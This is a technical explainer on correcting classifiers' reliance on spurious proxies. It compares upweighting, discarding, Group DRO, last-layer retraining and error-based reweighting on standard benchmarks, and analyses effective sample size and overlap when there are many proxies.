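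The same reasoning suggests that weights should keep their effect in reinforcement learning when the agent keeps training on new levels. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, ordinary sampling kept drawing new mazes, so an agent could not succeed by going to the corner in most mazes and memorising where the cheese was in the few exceptions. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents trained on a fixed set of levels for an average of 2,000 steps per level, so an agent probably saw each level more than once and could in principle have memorised some exceptions. An agent also sees levels repeatedly when training replays selected ones from a buffer.

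The maximum-margin theorems do not apply directly to reinforcement learning, because an agent learns from rewards instead of correct labels. Byrd and Lipton list reinforcement learning from previously recorded experience among the fields their findings affect, but they tested only classifiers. Weights may fail for another reason when an agent has no successful attempts to learn from. For example, an agent that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere. Multiplying the loss in those levels by 25 would add little until the agent sometimes found the cheese by chance.

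## Is it better to upweight, resample or discard, and what if the proxy is unlabelled?

If the training cases have group labels, discarding majority cases is usually a good first choice. On most standard tests it does about as well as more elaborate methods, and unlike importance weighting, it doesn't lose its effect as a large network fits the training data. Without group labels, the counterexamples are usually guessed from a model's mistakes, which works fairly well unless many of the training labels are wrong.

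Most research on this question uses the same four tests: Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which came up earlier, and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the proxy is whether a comment mentions a social group, such as women or Muslims. The last column shows how many cases remain after cutting every group to the size of the smallest.

| Test | Label | Proxy | Training cases | Smallest group | Left after discarding |
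|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 224 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 5,548 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neither | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 9,126 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without a mention | 50,924 |

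The proxies differ in strength across datasets. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures. In MultiNLI, 76% of the sentence pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain one. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention a social group are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest. The rarity of toxic comments is therefore a bigger problem there than the proxy.

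### Comparing the methods with group labels

Idrissi and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods that use group labels: resampling, discarding and Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). Group DRO changes the groups' weights during training, aiming for the parameters θ that make the highest group loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group g. In practice, each group has a share of the total weight. At each step, the program multiplies the share by $e^{\eta L_g}$ and rescales all the shares to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used, a group with a loss of 2 gains a factor of about 1.22 per step, and a group with a loss of 0.1 gains a factor of 1.01. An importance weight depends only on how rare a group is, whereas Group DRO stops favouring a rare group once the model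 handles it well.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Resampling groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding by group | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

The three balancing methods differ by no more than the margin of error on every test except MultiNLI. Discarding 97% of the CelebA portraits did no measurable harm. Idrissi and colleagues recommend discarding as the first method to try, because it trains about seven times faster than Group DRO, depends less on the choice of regularisation and stays stable in long training runs.

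Group DRO's lead of more than eight points on MultiNLI may be because equal groups are the wrong target there. Resampling and discarding both force the groups to be equal, while Group DRO can weight them unequally. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the best mixture for MultiNLI keeps the majority groups over-represented. Lost data doesn't seem to explain the lead, since discarding loses 96% of the sentence pairs but resampling, which keeps them all, did hardly any better.

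Idrissi and colleagues did not separately test upweighting, which on average gives the same loss as resampling. Hill and colleagues compared upweighting, resampling and discarding as ways of balancing classes instead of groups, and none was safe on every test. Upweighting did very badly on CelebA, where discarding did best. But discarding by class can do considerable damage on Waterbirds. Randomly cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water. The background still matches 95% of the remaining landbirds, so the model loses counterexamples without the proxy becoming any less useful.

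The 85.5% score for ordinary training on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Other studies below report between 57% and 81% for ordinary training on the same test. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods, so a method's score is useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same study.

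### Why does discarding cost so little?

The number of counterexamples may limit accuracy so strictly that extra majority cases hardly help. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves this for a simplified problem. Each case is a number x between 0 and 1, and the probability of each label is a gradually changing function of x that is the same for both groups. The training data contain $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority cases and $n_{\text{min}}$ counterexamples, while the test data contain equal shares of both.

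The result depends on how far the two groups share the same inputs. Chatterji and colleagues measure this with a number τ, which is 1 if both groups have the same distribution of inputs and 0 if no input can occur in both. They proved that for any learning method, there is some version of the problem where its expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big[(2-\tau)\,n_{\text{min}}+\tau\,n_{\text{maj}}\big]^{1/3}}.$$

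With 20 counterexamples and 980 majority cases, the quantity in brackets is 40 when τ is 0, about 50 when τ is 0.01 and 520 when τ is 0.5. The majority cases therefore contribute nothing when τ is 0 and most of the total when τ is 0.5.

Suppose x is below 0.5 in all the majority cases and above 0.5 in all the counterexamples. Even a million majority cases show the right answer only below 0.5. Above 0.5, the label could depend on x in many ways, and only counterexamples can rule any of them out.

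A simple method comes close to this limit. It discards majority cases until the groups are equal in size, divides the line into about $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ intervals, and predicts the most common label in each. Chatterji and colleagues proved that its excess error is at most a constant divided by $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$. When τ is small, the lower bound shrinks at the same rate, so no method can beat discarding by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Discarding is "minimax optimal" in this sense. At that rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many counterexamples.

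The theorem describes how fast errors can shrink but gives little idea of their size. With the 240 counterexamples in Waterbirds and τ at 0, the lower bound is an excess error of only 0.06 percentage points. The theorem also covers the worst case, in which knowledge about one group is almost no help with the other. But a network that can recognise a duck on water already has much of what it needs to recognise one on land. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to exploit some structure of this kind to do better than discarding.

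Their experiment with real images agrees with the theory. They started with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs, and trained networks with importance weights and early stopping. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test by about 6 points, while adding only cats helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio gained less than 2 points more than adding dogs alone.

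The 2022 paper *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* gives a different reason, which applies to linear classifiers that maximise the margin. When data has heavy tails, extreme cases are fairly common, and a group of 3,498 pictures will usually contain more extreme cases than a group of 56. Extreme cases determine where the maximum-margin boundary lies, so the large group pushes it towards the small one. Cutting the groups to equal size evens out the push from each side.

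### Keeping the features and refitting the last layer

Discarding before training means that a network has to learn about birds from 224 pictures. Last-layer retraining avoids this by learning from all the data and using a small balanced set only at the end. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the following procedure:

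1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Remove its last layer. The rest of the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features.
3. Take held-out pictures with group labels, and discard some at random until all the groups are equal.
4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these pictures by logistic regression, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

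The new layer weights each feature, so it can ignore background features and rely on bird features. In Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 pictures each, so a set balanced across the four groups has 532. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out pictures work considerably better than training pictures, probably because the network has already memorised many of the training counterexamples.

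The procedure can work only if ordinary training has produced features of the bird. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on pictures with 95% matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. Even a network trained without any counterexamples went from 38.4% to 94.0%. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background more weight. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may already have had good features for recognising birds.

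The same researchers then trained networks without this head start on paired images of digits and vehicles, like those in Lee and colleagues' study. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. When 1% of the images were counterexamples, it identified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if it still relies mostly on the proxy.

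Refitting the last layer also helps explain why Group DRO works. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) got 68.8% on Waterbirds with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they refitted the last layer of both networks, the ordinary one scored 91.1% and the Group DRO one 90.0%. Group DRO had evidently used the features better without learning better ones. After refitting, no balancing method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points on any of their six datasets.

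### What makes last-layer retraining work?

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the last layer helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested two explanations for this in December 2025.

Their initial hypothesis was that the features of all the cases in a class may collapse towards a single point during training. Majority cases would mostly determine that point and so bias the original last layer. The features of held-out cases would not have collapsed, so a new last layer trained on them could find a maximum-margin boundary that depends less on the proxy.

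The evidence did not support this. The features did not collapse on any of the four standard tests, even after more than three times the usual training. A group's smallest margin in the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly. The new layers did not reach the maximum-margin boundary even after ten times the usual number of steps. This slow convergence suggests that importance weights may keep some effect for longer than theorems about unlimited training imply.

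Hill and colleagues then tested whether the balance of the held-out data explained the gain. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out data, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Refitting helped considerably when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and did harm when they were worse balanced. When the balance was the same, refitting gave no significant gain.

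This explains most of the earlier results too. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had refitted on the validation data, which are much better balanced than the training data. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had resampled the classes when training the original network, which made that network worse and left more room for improvement. Last-layer retraining therefore offers a way to apply balancing with group labels for only a small held-out set.

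### A case where reliance on the proxy remained

A model can still use the proxy despite high accuracy after refitting. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them on the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing counterexamples, using 60 for refitting and 479 for testing.

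| Group | Accuracy before refitting (%) | Accuracy after refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the group that was originally worst rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%.

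Maps of the image regions behind each answer showed that the refitted model still sometimes responded to the patch. Some features responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can reweight such a feature but can't separate its two responses. Le and colleagues warn that these maps may be inaccurate, but the accuracies also suggest that the model used the patch, since it did better on both kinds of lesion when a patch was present. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

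The last layer may also rely on a proxy because its features vary more. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains that a feature on five times the scale needs a coefficient only one fifth as large to have the same effect. A maximum-margin classifier keeps its coefficients small, so it relies more on that feature. Whitening rescales the features to have equal variance and removes the correlations between them. It needs no group labels, and it can also improve last-layer retraining on a balanced set. But when there are about as many features as cases, whitening can greatly inflate features that are mostly noise, so the researchers used a correction that limits this.

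### Inferring counterexamples from mistakes

If nobody has recorded the proxy, a model's mistakes can suggest which cases are counterexamples. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, collects the training cases that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those cases many times. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird photographs, a first model that had learned only the background would get exactly the 20 counterexamples wrong. Repeating each of them 50 times would give 1,000 copies to balance the 980 matched photographs.

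The first model in Just Train Twice has to train long enough to learn the proxy but stop before it memorises the exceptions. Idrissi and colleagues tried stopping it after 40, 50 or 60 passes through the data on Waterbirds and after 1, 5 or 10 on CelebA, with between 4 and 100 copies of each example it got wrong. Averaged over the four standard tests, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. Resampling the classes equally, which also needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2%.

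Learning from Failure, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two networks side by side. One uses a loss that emphasises cases it already finds easy, which pushes it towards the proxy. The other is the model that the developers want to use, and it gives each case x the weight

$$W(x)=\frac{L_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{L_{\text{proxy}}(x)+L_{\text{target}}(x)},$$

where $L_{\text{proxy}}$ and $L_{\text{target}}$ are the two networks' losses on that case. Suppose a waterbird on land has a loss of 3 in the proxy network and 0.5 in the target network. Its weight is then 0.86. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.02 and 0.5 gets a weight of 0.04.

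The weights stop being useful if the proxy network memorises the counterexamples. Once its loss on the waterbird on land also falls to 0.02, both pictures get the same weight. *Echoes* (2023) addresses this by giving suspected counterexamples less weight when training the proxy network. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022), counterexamples can interfere with the proxy network even when they make up only 1% of the data. Its method first trains several proxy networks to find likely counterexamples, then leaves those out when training the final one.

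Automatic feature reweighting, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines error-based weights with last-layer retraining. It uses held-out cases from the same distribution as the training data and gives case i the weight

$$\omega_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to the correct label, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out cases with that label. The setting γ controls how much the weights favour mistakes. If γ is 5, a waterbird on land with a probability of 0.10 gets about 70 times the weight of a waterbird on water with a probability of 0.95. If γ is 0, the weights only balance the classes. Hill and colleagues conclude that this method also works by making the groups more equal.

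### When wrong labels look like counterexamples

A mistake can also mean that the label is wrong or the picture is hard to read. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the set of 1,000 photographs are wrong, spread evenly over the groups. A model that uses only the background will disagree with the labels of 98 mislabelled photographs with matching backgrounds and 18 correctly labelled counterexamples. About 84% of the photographs that Just Train Twice repeats would then be mislabelled.

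Selecting game levels by regret avoids a similar problem. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best achievable result, so an unsolvable level has no regret however badly the agent does. A classifier's loss doesn't account for the best achievable result, so an unreadable or mislabelled photograph can have the same loss as a useful one.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on Waterbirds after randomly flipping a share of the training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The figures for Just Train Twice come from an earlier study by other researchers.

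| Method | No flipped labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Optimal-transport reweighting | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Label noise hurts Group DRO even though the method has group labels. If the program forms groups from the recorded labels, flipping 10% of them moves about 350 landbirds on land into the group for waterbirds on land, where only about 50 real members remain. The group's loss stays high, so Group DRO keeps raising its weight.

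Optimal-transport reweighting, which Jo and colleagues propose, compares the training pictures with a reference set of validation pictures instead of using mistakes. On Waterbirds, the reference set consists of 599 known counterexamples. Within each class, the method matches the training pictures to the reference pictures so that the total difference between their features is as small as possible. For each training picture, it then calculates $f_i$, which measures how much that total would rise if the picture counted for more. The picture's weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\kappa}$, where κ controls how much the weights vary.

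A real waterbird on land is similar to the reference waterbirds, so it gets a high weight. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird is less similar and gets a low one. On a scale where equal weighting is 1, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land. When Jo and colleagues weighted each picture only by its distance to the nearest reference pictures, worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% with matching. Under matching, many similar training pictures must share the same few reference pictures, so they can't all get high weights.

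The method also worked when counterexamples were rare. In one experiment, the label was whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the proxy was its colour. As the share of counterexamples in the training data fell from 20% to 1%, worst-group accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.1%. All the labels were correct in this experiment, and Jo and colleagues did not run other methods for comparison.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the method needed many counterexamples from outside the training set. The training set had 30,000 images, so 1% is 300, while the validation set had 10,000 images, half of them counterexamples. A developer with 5,000 labelled counterexamples could refit the last layer on them or add them to the training data. The Waterbirds experiment is more encouraging, because worst-group accuracy was still 89.8% with only about 60 reference images, although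 Jo and colleagues used the full validation set to choose the settings.

### Signals other than early mistakes

The previous section described how large networks memorise counterexamples while using the proxy for everything else. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses this to find the counterexamples after training. Blurring a picture should change the network's answer if the network memorised the picture from its fine details, but not if it relies on the background, since a blurred lake still looks like a lake.

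Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training picture and flagged those where a fully trained network's prediction changed. This picked out 70.4% of the counterexamples, but only 36.6% of the flagged pictures were counterexamples. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and retrained the network, sampling the four groups equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

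Such imprecise flags can help because they make the background a much less reliable guide, though still a useful one. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, and the flagged pictures supply half of the waterbirds that the network sees in retraining. By a simple calculation, roughly 26% of the waterbirds it sees are then on land, up from 5%. The share of landbirds on water rises from 5% to about 18%.

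Kumar used one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur. A network also has to memorise mislabelled pictures, so blurring would probably flag them too. Blurring also suits this particular proxy. If the proxy were a fine texture, blurring would destroy it and change the answers for most pictures instead. Someone who knew nothing about the proxy would not know which kind of disturbance to use.

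Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to separate pictures with misleading backgrounds from pictures of birds that are hard to recognise. They train one network to learn the proxy by repeatedly giving more weight to the cases with the lowest loss. They then train a second network with the first network's predictions added to its own scores, so it has little to gain from learning the proxy again. They use a case's average loss in the first network to measure how hard it is to classify by the proxy, and its average loss in the second to measure how hard it is to classify by the intended feature.

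The program treats cases that are hard to classify by the proxy as likely counterexamples and keeps as many as fit in a chosen budget. It fills the remaining places with majority cases. If the budget is small, it chooses majority cases from the whole range of difficulty for the intended feature, to keep the set varied. If the budget is larger, it prefers majority cases where the intended feature is easy to recognise, because the network is more likely to use the background when the background is simple and the bird is hard to recognise.

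Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen in this way, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. Training on the full set gave 81.2% with balanced classes and 90.0% with balanced groups. The budget happens to suit this dataset very well, because a tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 pictures, twice the number of counterexamples. A selection that included every counterexample would therefore have equal numbers of matched and mismatched pictures.

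When only 0.5% of the coloured digits were counterexamples, even a perfect selection would have contained just 5% counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 56.6% to 83.4%, which is better evidence for the method. But a mislabelled picture is also hard to classify by the proxy, so the program would tend to keep it. Fazla and Hashemi did not add wrong labels to test this.

### Which methods still need labelled validation data?

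Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and automatic feature reweighting use no group labels for the training cases, but researchers got the published results by using group labels in the validation data to choose settings such as the number of copies, the value of γ or the stopping point. Standard optimal-transport reweighting also uses these labels to build its reference set.

These labels matter because they are needed to choose settings by worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues used average validation accuracy instead, every method did much worse. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four standard tests.

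| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen with group labels | Settings chosen without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Resampling classes | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Discarding by group | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Without validation labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training, while simply resampling the classes did better than both.

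Kumar's method and Fazla and Hashemi's method use no group labels at either stage. Jo and colleagues also tested a version of their method without group labels. They used the whole Waterbirds validation set as the reference and chose the settings by average accuracy. This version reached 89.3%, but half the pictures in that validation set are counterexamples. A validation set drawn the same way as the training data would have contained only about 5% counterexamples, and people can usually collect one with more only if they have already noticed the proxy.

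## Why does balancing become harder as proxies multiply?

With each additional independent proxy, examples that contradict all of the proxies become rarer and need larger weights. A dataset large enough to correct for one proxy can therefore be almost useless for correcting for ten. Balancing only some of the proxies requires less data, but the model may then rely more on the others.

Real datasets often contain several proxies. The standard tests usually label only one each, but *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats seven annotated attributes of the CelebA portraits, including lipstick, heavy makeup and youth, as possible proxies for blond hair. Seven two-valued attributes and a two-valued label make 256 groups, compared with four when there is only one such attribute.

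### How much are weighted cases worth?

The 1,000 weighted bird photographs had an effective sample size of only about 78 equally weighted cases. For weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the general formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The photographs' weights add up to 1,000 and the squares of the weights add up to about 12,755, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/12,755, or about 78. The 20 counterexamples have a weight of 25 each and account for 98% of the sum of squares.

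When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is simply n divided by the mean squared weight. This makes it easy to see what happens with d proxies. Suppose that each agrees with the label in 90% of training cases, that they are independent given the label, and that each should agree only 50% of the time in the target. A proxy multiplies a case's weight by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 if it agrees with the label and by 0.5/0.1 = 5 if it doesn't. The mean squared weight for one proxy is then

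$$0.9\left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^2+0.1\,(5)^2=\tfrac{25}{9}\approx 2.78.$$

For d independent proxies, it is (25/9)^d. With ten proxies that is about 27,400, so a million cases are worth about 37.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, arrived at a much smaller requirement. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the weight over target cases:

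$$D=\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

They proved that if n = e^(D+t) for some t ≥ 0, the weighted average of a loss between 0 and 1 differs from its target value, on average, by at most

$$e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_q\big(\log w> D+t/2\big)}.$$

The probability here is the chance that a target case has an unusually large weight. Conversely, if the number of cases, n, is far below e^D, even the average weight, which should be 1, will probably come out too low. So when the logarithm of the weight varies little, about e^D cases are both necessary and sufficient.

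For one proxy, the divergence D is ½ log(5/9) + ½ log 5, or about 0.511 nats (units of natural logarithm). The divergences of independent proxies add up, so ten proxies give 5.11 nats and require about 165 cases.

| Proxies | Mean squared weight | Effective size of a million cases | Cases needed by e^D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 360,000 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 130,000 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 165 | 6,000 | 13 |
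| 10 | 27,400 | 37 | 165 |

The figure of 165 is only a rough guide because, with ten proxies, the log weight of a target case has a standard deviation of about 3.5, which corresponds to a factor of 32 in the number of cases. The error bound is also loose, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. For a million cases and ten proxies, it is 0.94, which barely constrains a loss between 0 and 1.

### Why do the two measures differ?

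The mean squared weight depends mostly on extremely rare cases. The next table sorts the cases in the ten-proxy example by how many proxies disagree with the label.

| Misleading proxies | Expected cases in a million | Weight of each | Share of target | Share of mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 998,365 | 18 or less | 38% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 1,488 | 165 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 138 | 1,488 | 21% | 1% |
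| 7 | 9 | 13,396 | 12% | 6% |
| 8 to 10 | 0.4 | Over 120,000 | 5% | 93% |

About two in three datasets of a million cases would contain no cases from the last row. In such a dataset, the effective sample size computed from the actual weights would be around 465, not 37. The higher figure looks better only because about 5% of the target is missing.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that mean squared error is too strict a test for rejecting a weighted estimate, because it can be infinite even when large errors are very unlikely. The paper suggests another effective sample size for such cases, n divided by the exponential of the divergence between the normalised weights and equal ones. By that measure, the 1,000 bird photographs are equivalent to 280 equally weighted ones instead of 78.

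The smaller requirement is little help to a developer who cares about the worst group. Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved a version of their theorem for rare events, where an estimate has to be accurate relative to the event's probability. All ten proxies mislead in one training case out of ten billion, so a developer needs about ten billion cases to estimate the loss when they all mislead.

They also warn against judging the weights by the variance estimated from the same sample, which can be small long before the estimate is accurate. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, with 1% as a possible threshold. In the ten-proxy example, one case with seven misleading proxies would have about 1.4% of the total weight, and one with eight would have about 11%.

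### When many proxies count as few

These calculations assume independent proxies. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) argue in *Importance Sampling* that the common claim that importance sampling fails in high dimensions has no clear meaning until "dimension" is defined. One of their examples is weather forecasting, where the unknown state may have a billion components. The difficulty depends on the distance between the sampling and target distributions, which need not grow with the number of components.

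Doubling the resolution of the bird photographs quadruples the number of pixels, but the effective sample size stays at 78 because the weights depend only on the bird and the background. Ten proxies can also all be signs of the same background, such as reeds, ripples and reflections. If they always agree, the weights are the same as for one proxy, and a million cases have an effective sample size of 360,000. The CelebA attributes probably overlap too, since lipstick and heavy makeup tend to occur together.

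A less demanding target also helps. The calculation above made all 1,024 combinations of proxy values equally common for each label, but the proxies can't predict the label as long as both labels are equally common within each combination. Discarding cases until this holds would leave about 1,780 of the million. With 20 such proxies, it would leave only about 8.

Capping the weights is another compromise. Kimura and Hino describe relative weights, q/((1 − λ)p + λq), which never exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and ten proxies, the effective sample size rises to about 76,000. But each proxy still agrees with the label in 69% of the weighted data. A model could still do very well by combining the proxies, since a majority vote of the ten is right about 97% of the time.

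### What does overlap require of many proxies?

Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a medical treatment that was not randomly assigned. They compare treated and untreated patients with the same covariates, such as age and medical history, which requires overlap between the two groups. Strict overlap means that, for some η above zero, the probability of treatment is between η and 1 − η for all values of the covariates.

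The same condition applies to balancing, with the label in place of the treatment and the proxies in place of the covariates. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and that two independent proxies, each right 90% of the time, both indicate a waterbird. The chance that the bird is a landbird is then 0.01/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%. With three proxies all agreeing, it is about 0.14%, and with ten it is about three in ten billion. Overlap still holds in principle, whereas it fails in a dataset where the goal and the proxy always coincide. But strict overlap with η = 1% allows only two such proxies.

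D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, proved a general result of this kind. If the two groups have mean values $\mu_0^{(k)}$ and $\mu_1^{(k)}$ for covariate k, strict overlap implies

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\mu_0^{(k)}-\mu_1^{(k)}\right|\le \sqrt{\frac{\|\Sigma\|\,B}{d}}.$$

B depends on η and the group sizes, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix within a group. ‖Σ‖ is large when many covariates vary together. For independent yes-or-no covariates, it is at most 1/4. With equal groups and η = 1%, the average difference is then at most 4.9/√d, which is 49 percentage points for 100 covariates and about 5 for 10,000.

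If there are thousands of independent proxies, strict overlap requires most of them to be nearly useless for predicting the label. Collecting more data from the same source does not change this, because it is a property of the distribution. D'Amour and colleagues identify two exceptions. The proxies may be strongly correlated, or the label may depend on them only through some simple summary that itself satisfies strict overlap.

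*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that including more covariates makes it more plausible that the analysis accounts for everything relevant, but also makes the treatment more predictable and overlap less plausible. Similarly, a developer who names more proxies leaves fewer uncorrected but has fewer comparable cases to balance.

D'Amour and colleagues also showed that under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the treatment from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. In practice, if a classifier that sees only the proxies predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy on new cases, strict overlap with η = 1% does not hold.

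### Estimating weights for unnamed proxies

Developers often haven't identified the proxies, which may be patterns of pixels or turns of phrase, so they have to estimate q/p from samples of training and target data. Kimura and Hino note that these estimates are much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. Small errors also compound, so if the estimated factor for each of ten proxies is 10% too high, the final weight is about 2.6 times its correct value.

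A simple approach is to choose weights that give the training data the same average features as the target data. Kimura and Hino point out that matching a finite number of averages does not guarantee the right weights. For example, two sets of photographs could have the same average greenness and brightness but differ in how often the green photographs are bright. Another approach, telescoping density ratio estimation, builds a chain of intermediate datasets between the training and target data, estimates the density ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiplies these ratios together. Each one is easier to estimate than the direct ratio between training and target data. But even perfect estimates would leave the effective sample size in the ten-proxy example at 37.

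### Can text be balanced by hand?

In text, every word may be a proxy. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language-understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. They want data in which each label is equally likely given any single word.

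One model treats human bias as selective rejection. Suppose a person compiling reviews rejects a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The share of the remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), or 52.6% if r is 10%. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves this bias in place but reduces the random noise that hides it. In a strict test covering 28,000 words, a bias of this size would be detectable after about 9,000 occurrences of the word.

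Gardner and colleagues applied such a test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. A very large number of words failed, including ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". They also gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. The model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly associated with that label than when it was weakly associated. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model uses these words in a sentence.

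Editing examples can reduce the correlations. Under strong independence assumptions, the researchers proved that edits remove single-word correlations from the edited data if they change the label half the time for each word they affect. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label a little less than half the time, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable correlation. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlated words as the originals. For example, if 60% of reviews containing "plot" are positive and every edit reverses the label but keeps the word, 60% of the edited reviews are negative, so "plot" is still correlated with the label.

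Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough. Their example is a tiny set of reviews:

| Use | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | Positive |
| Training | very bad | Negative |
| Training | not good | Negative |
| Training | not bad | Positive |
| Test | not very good | Negative |
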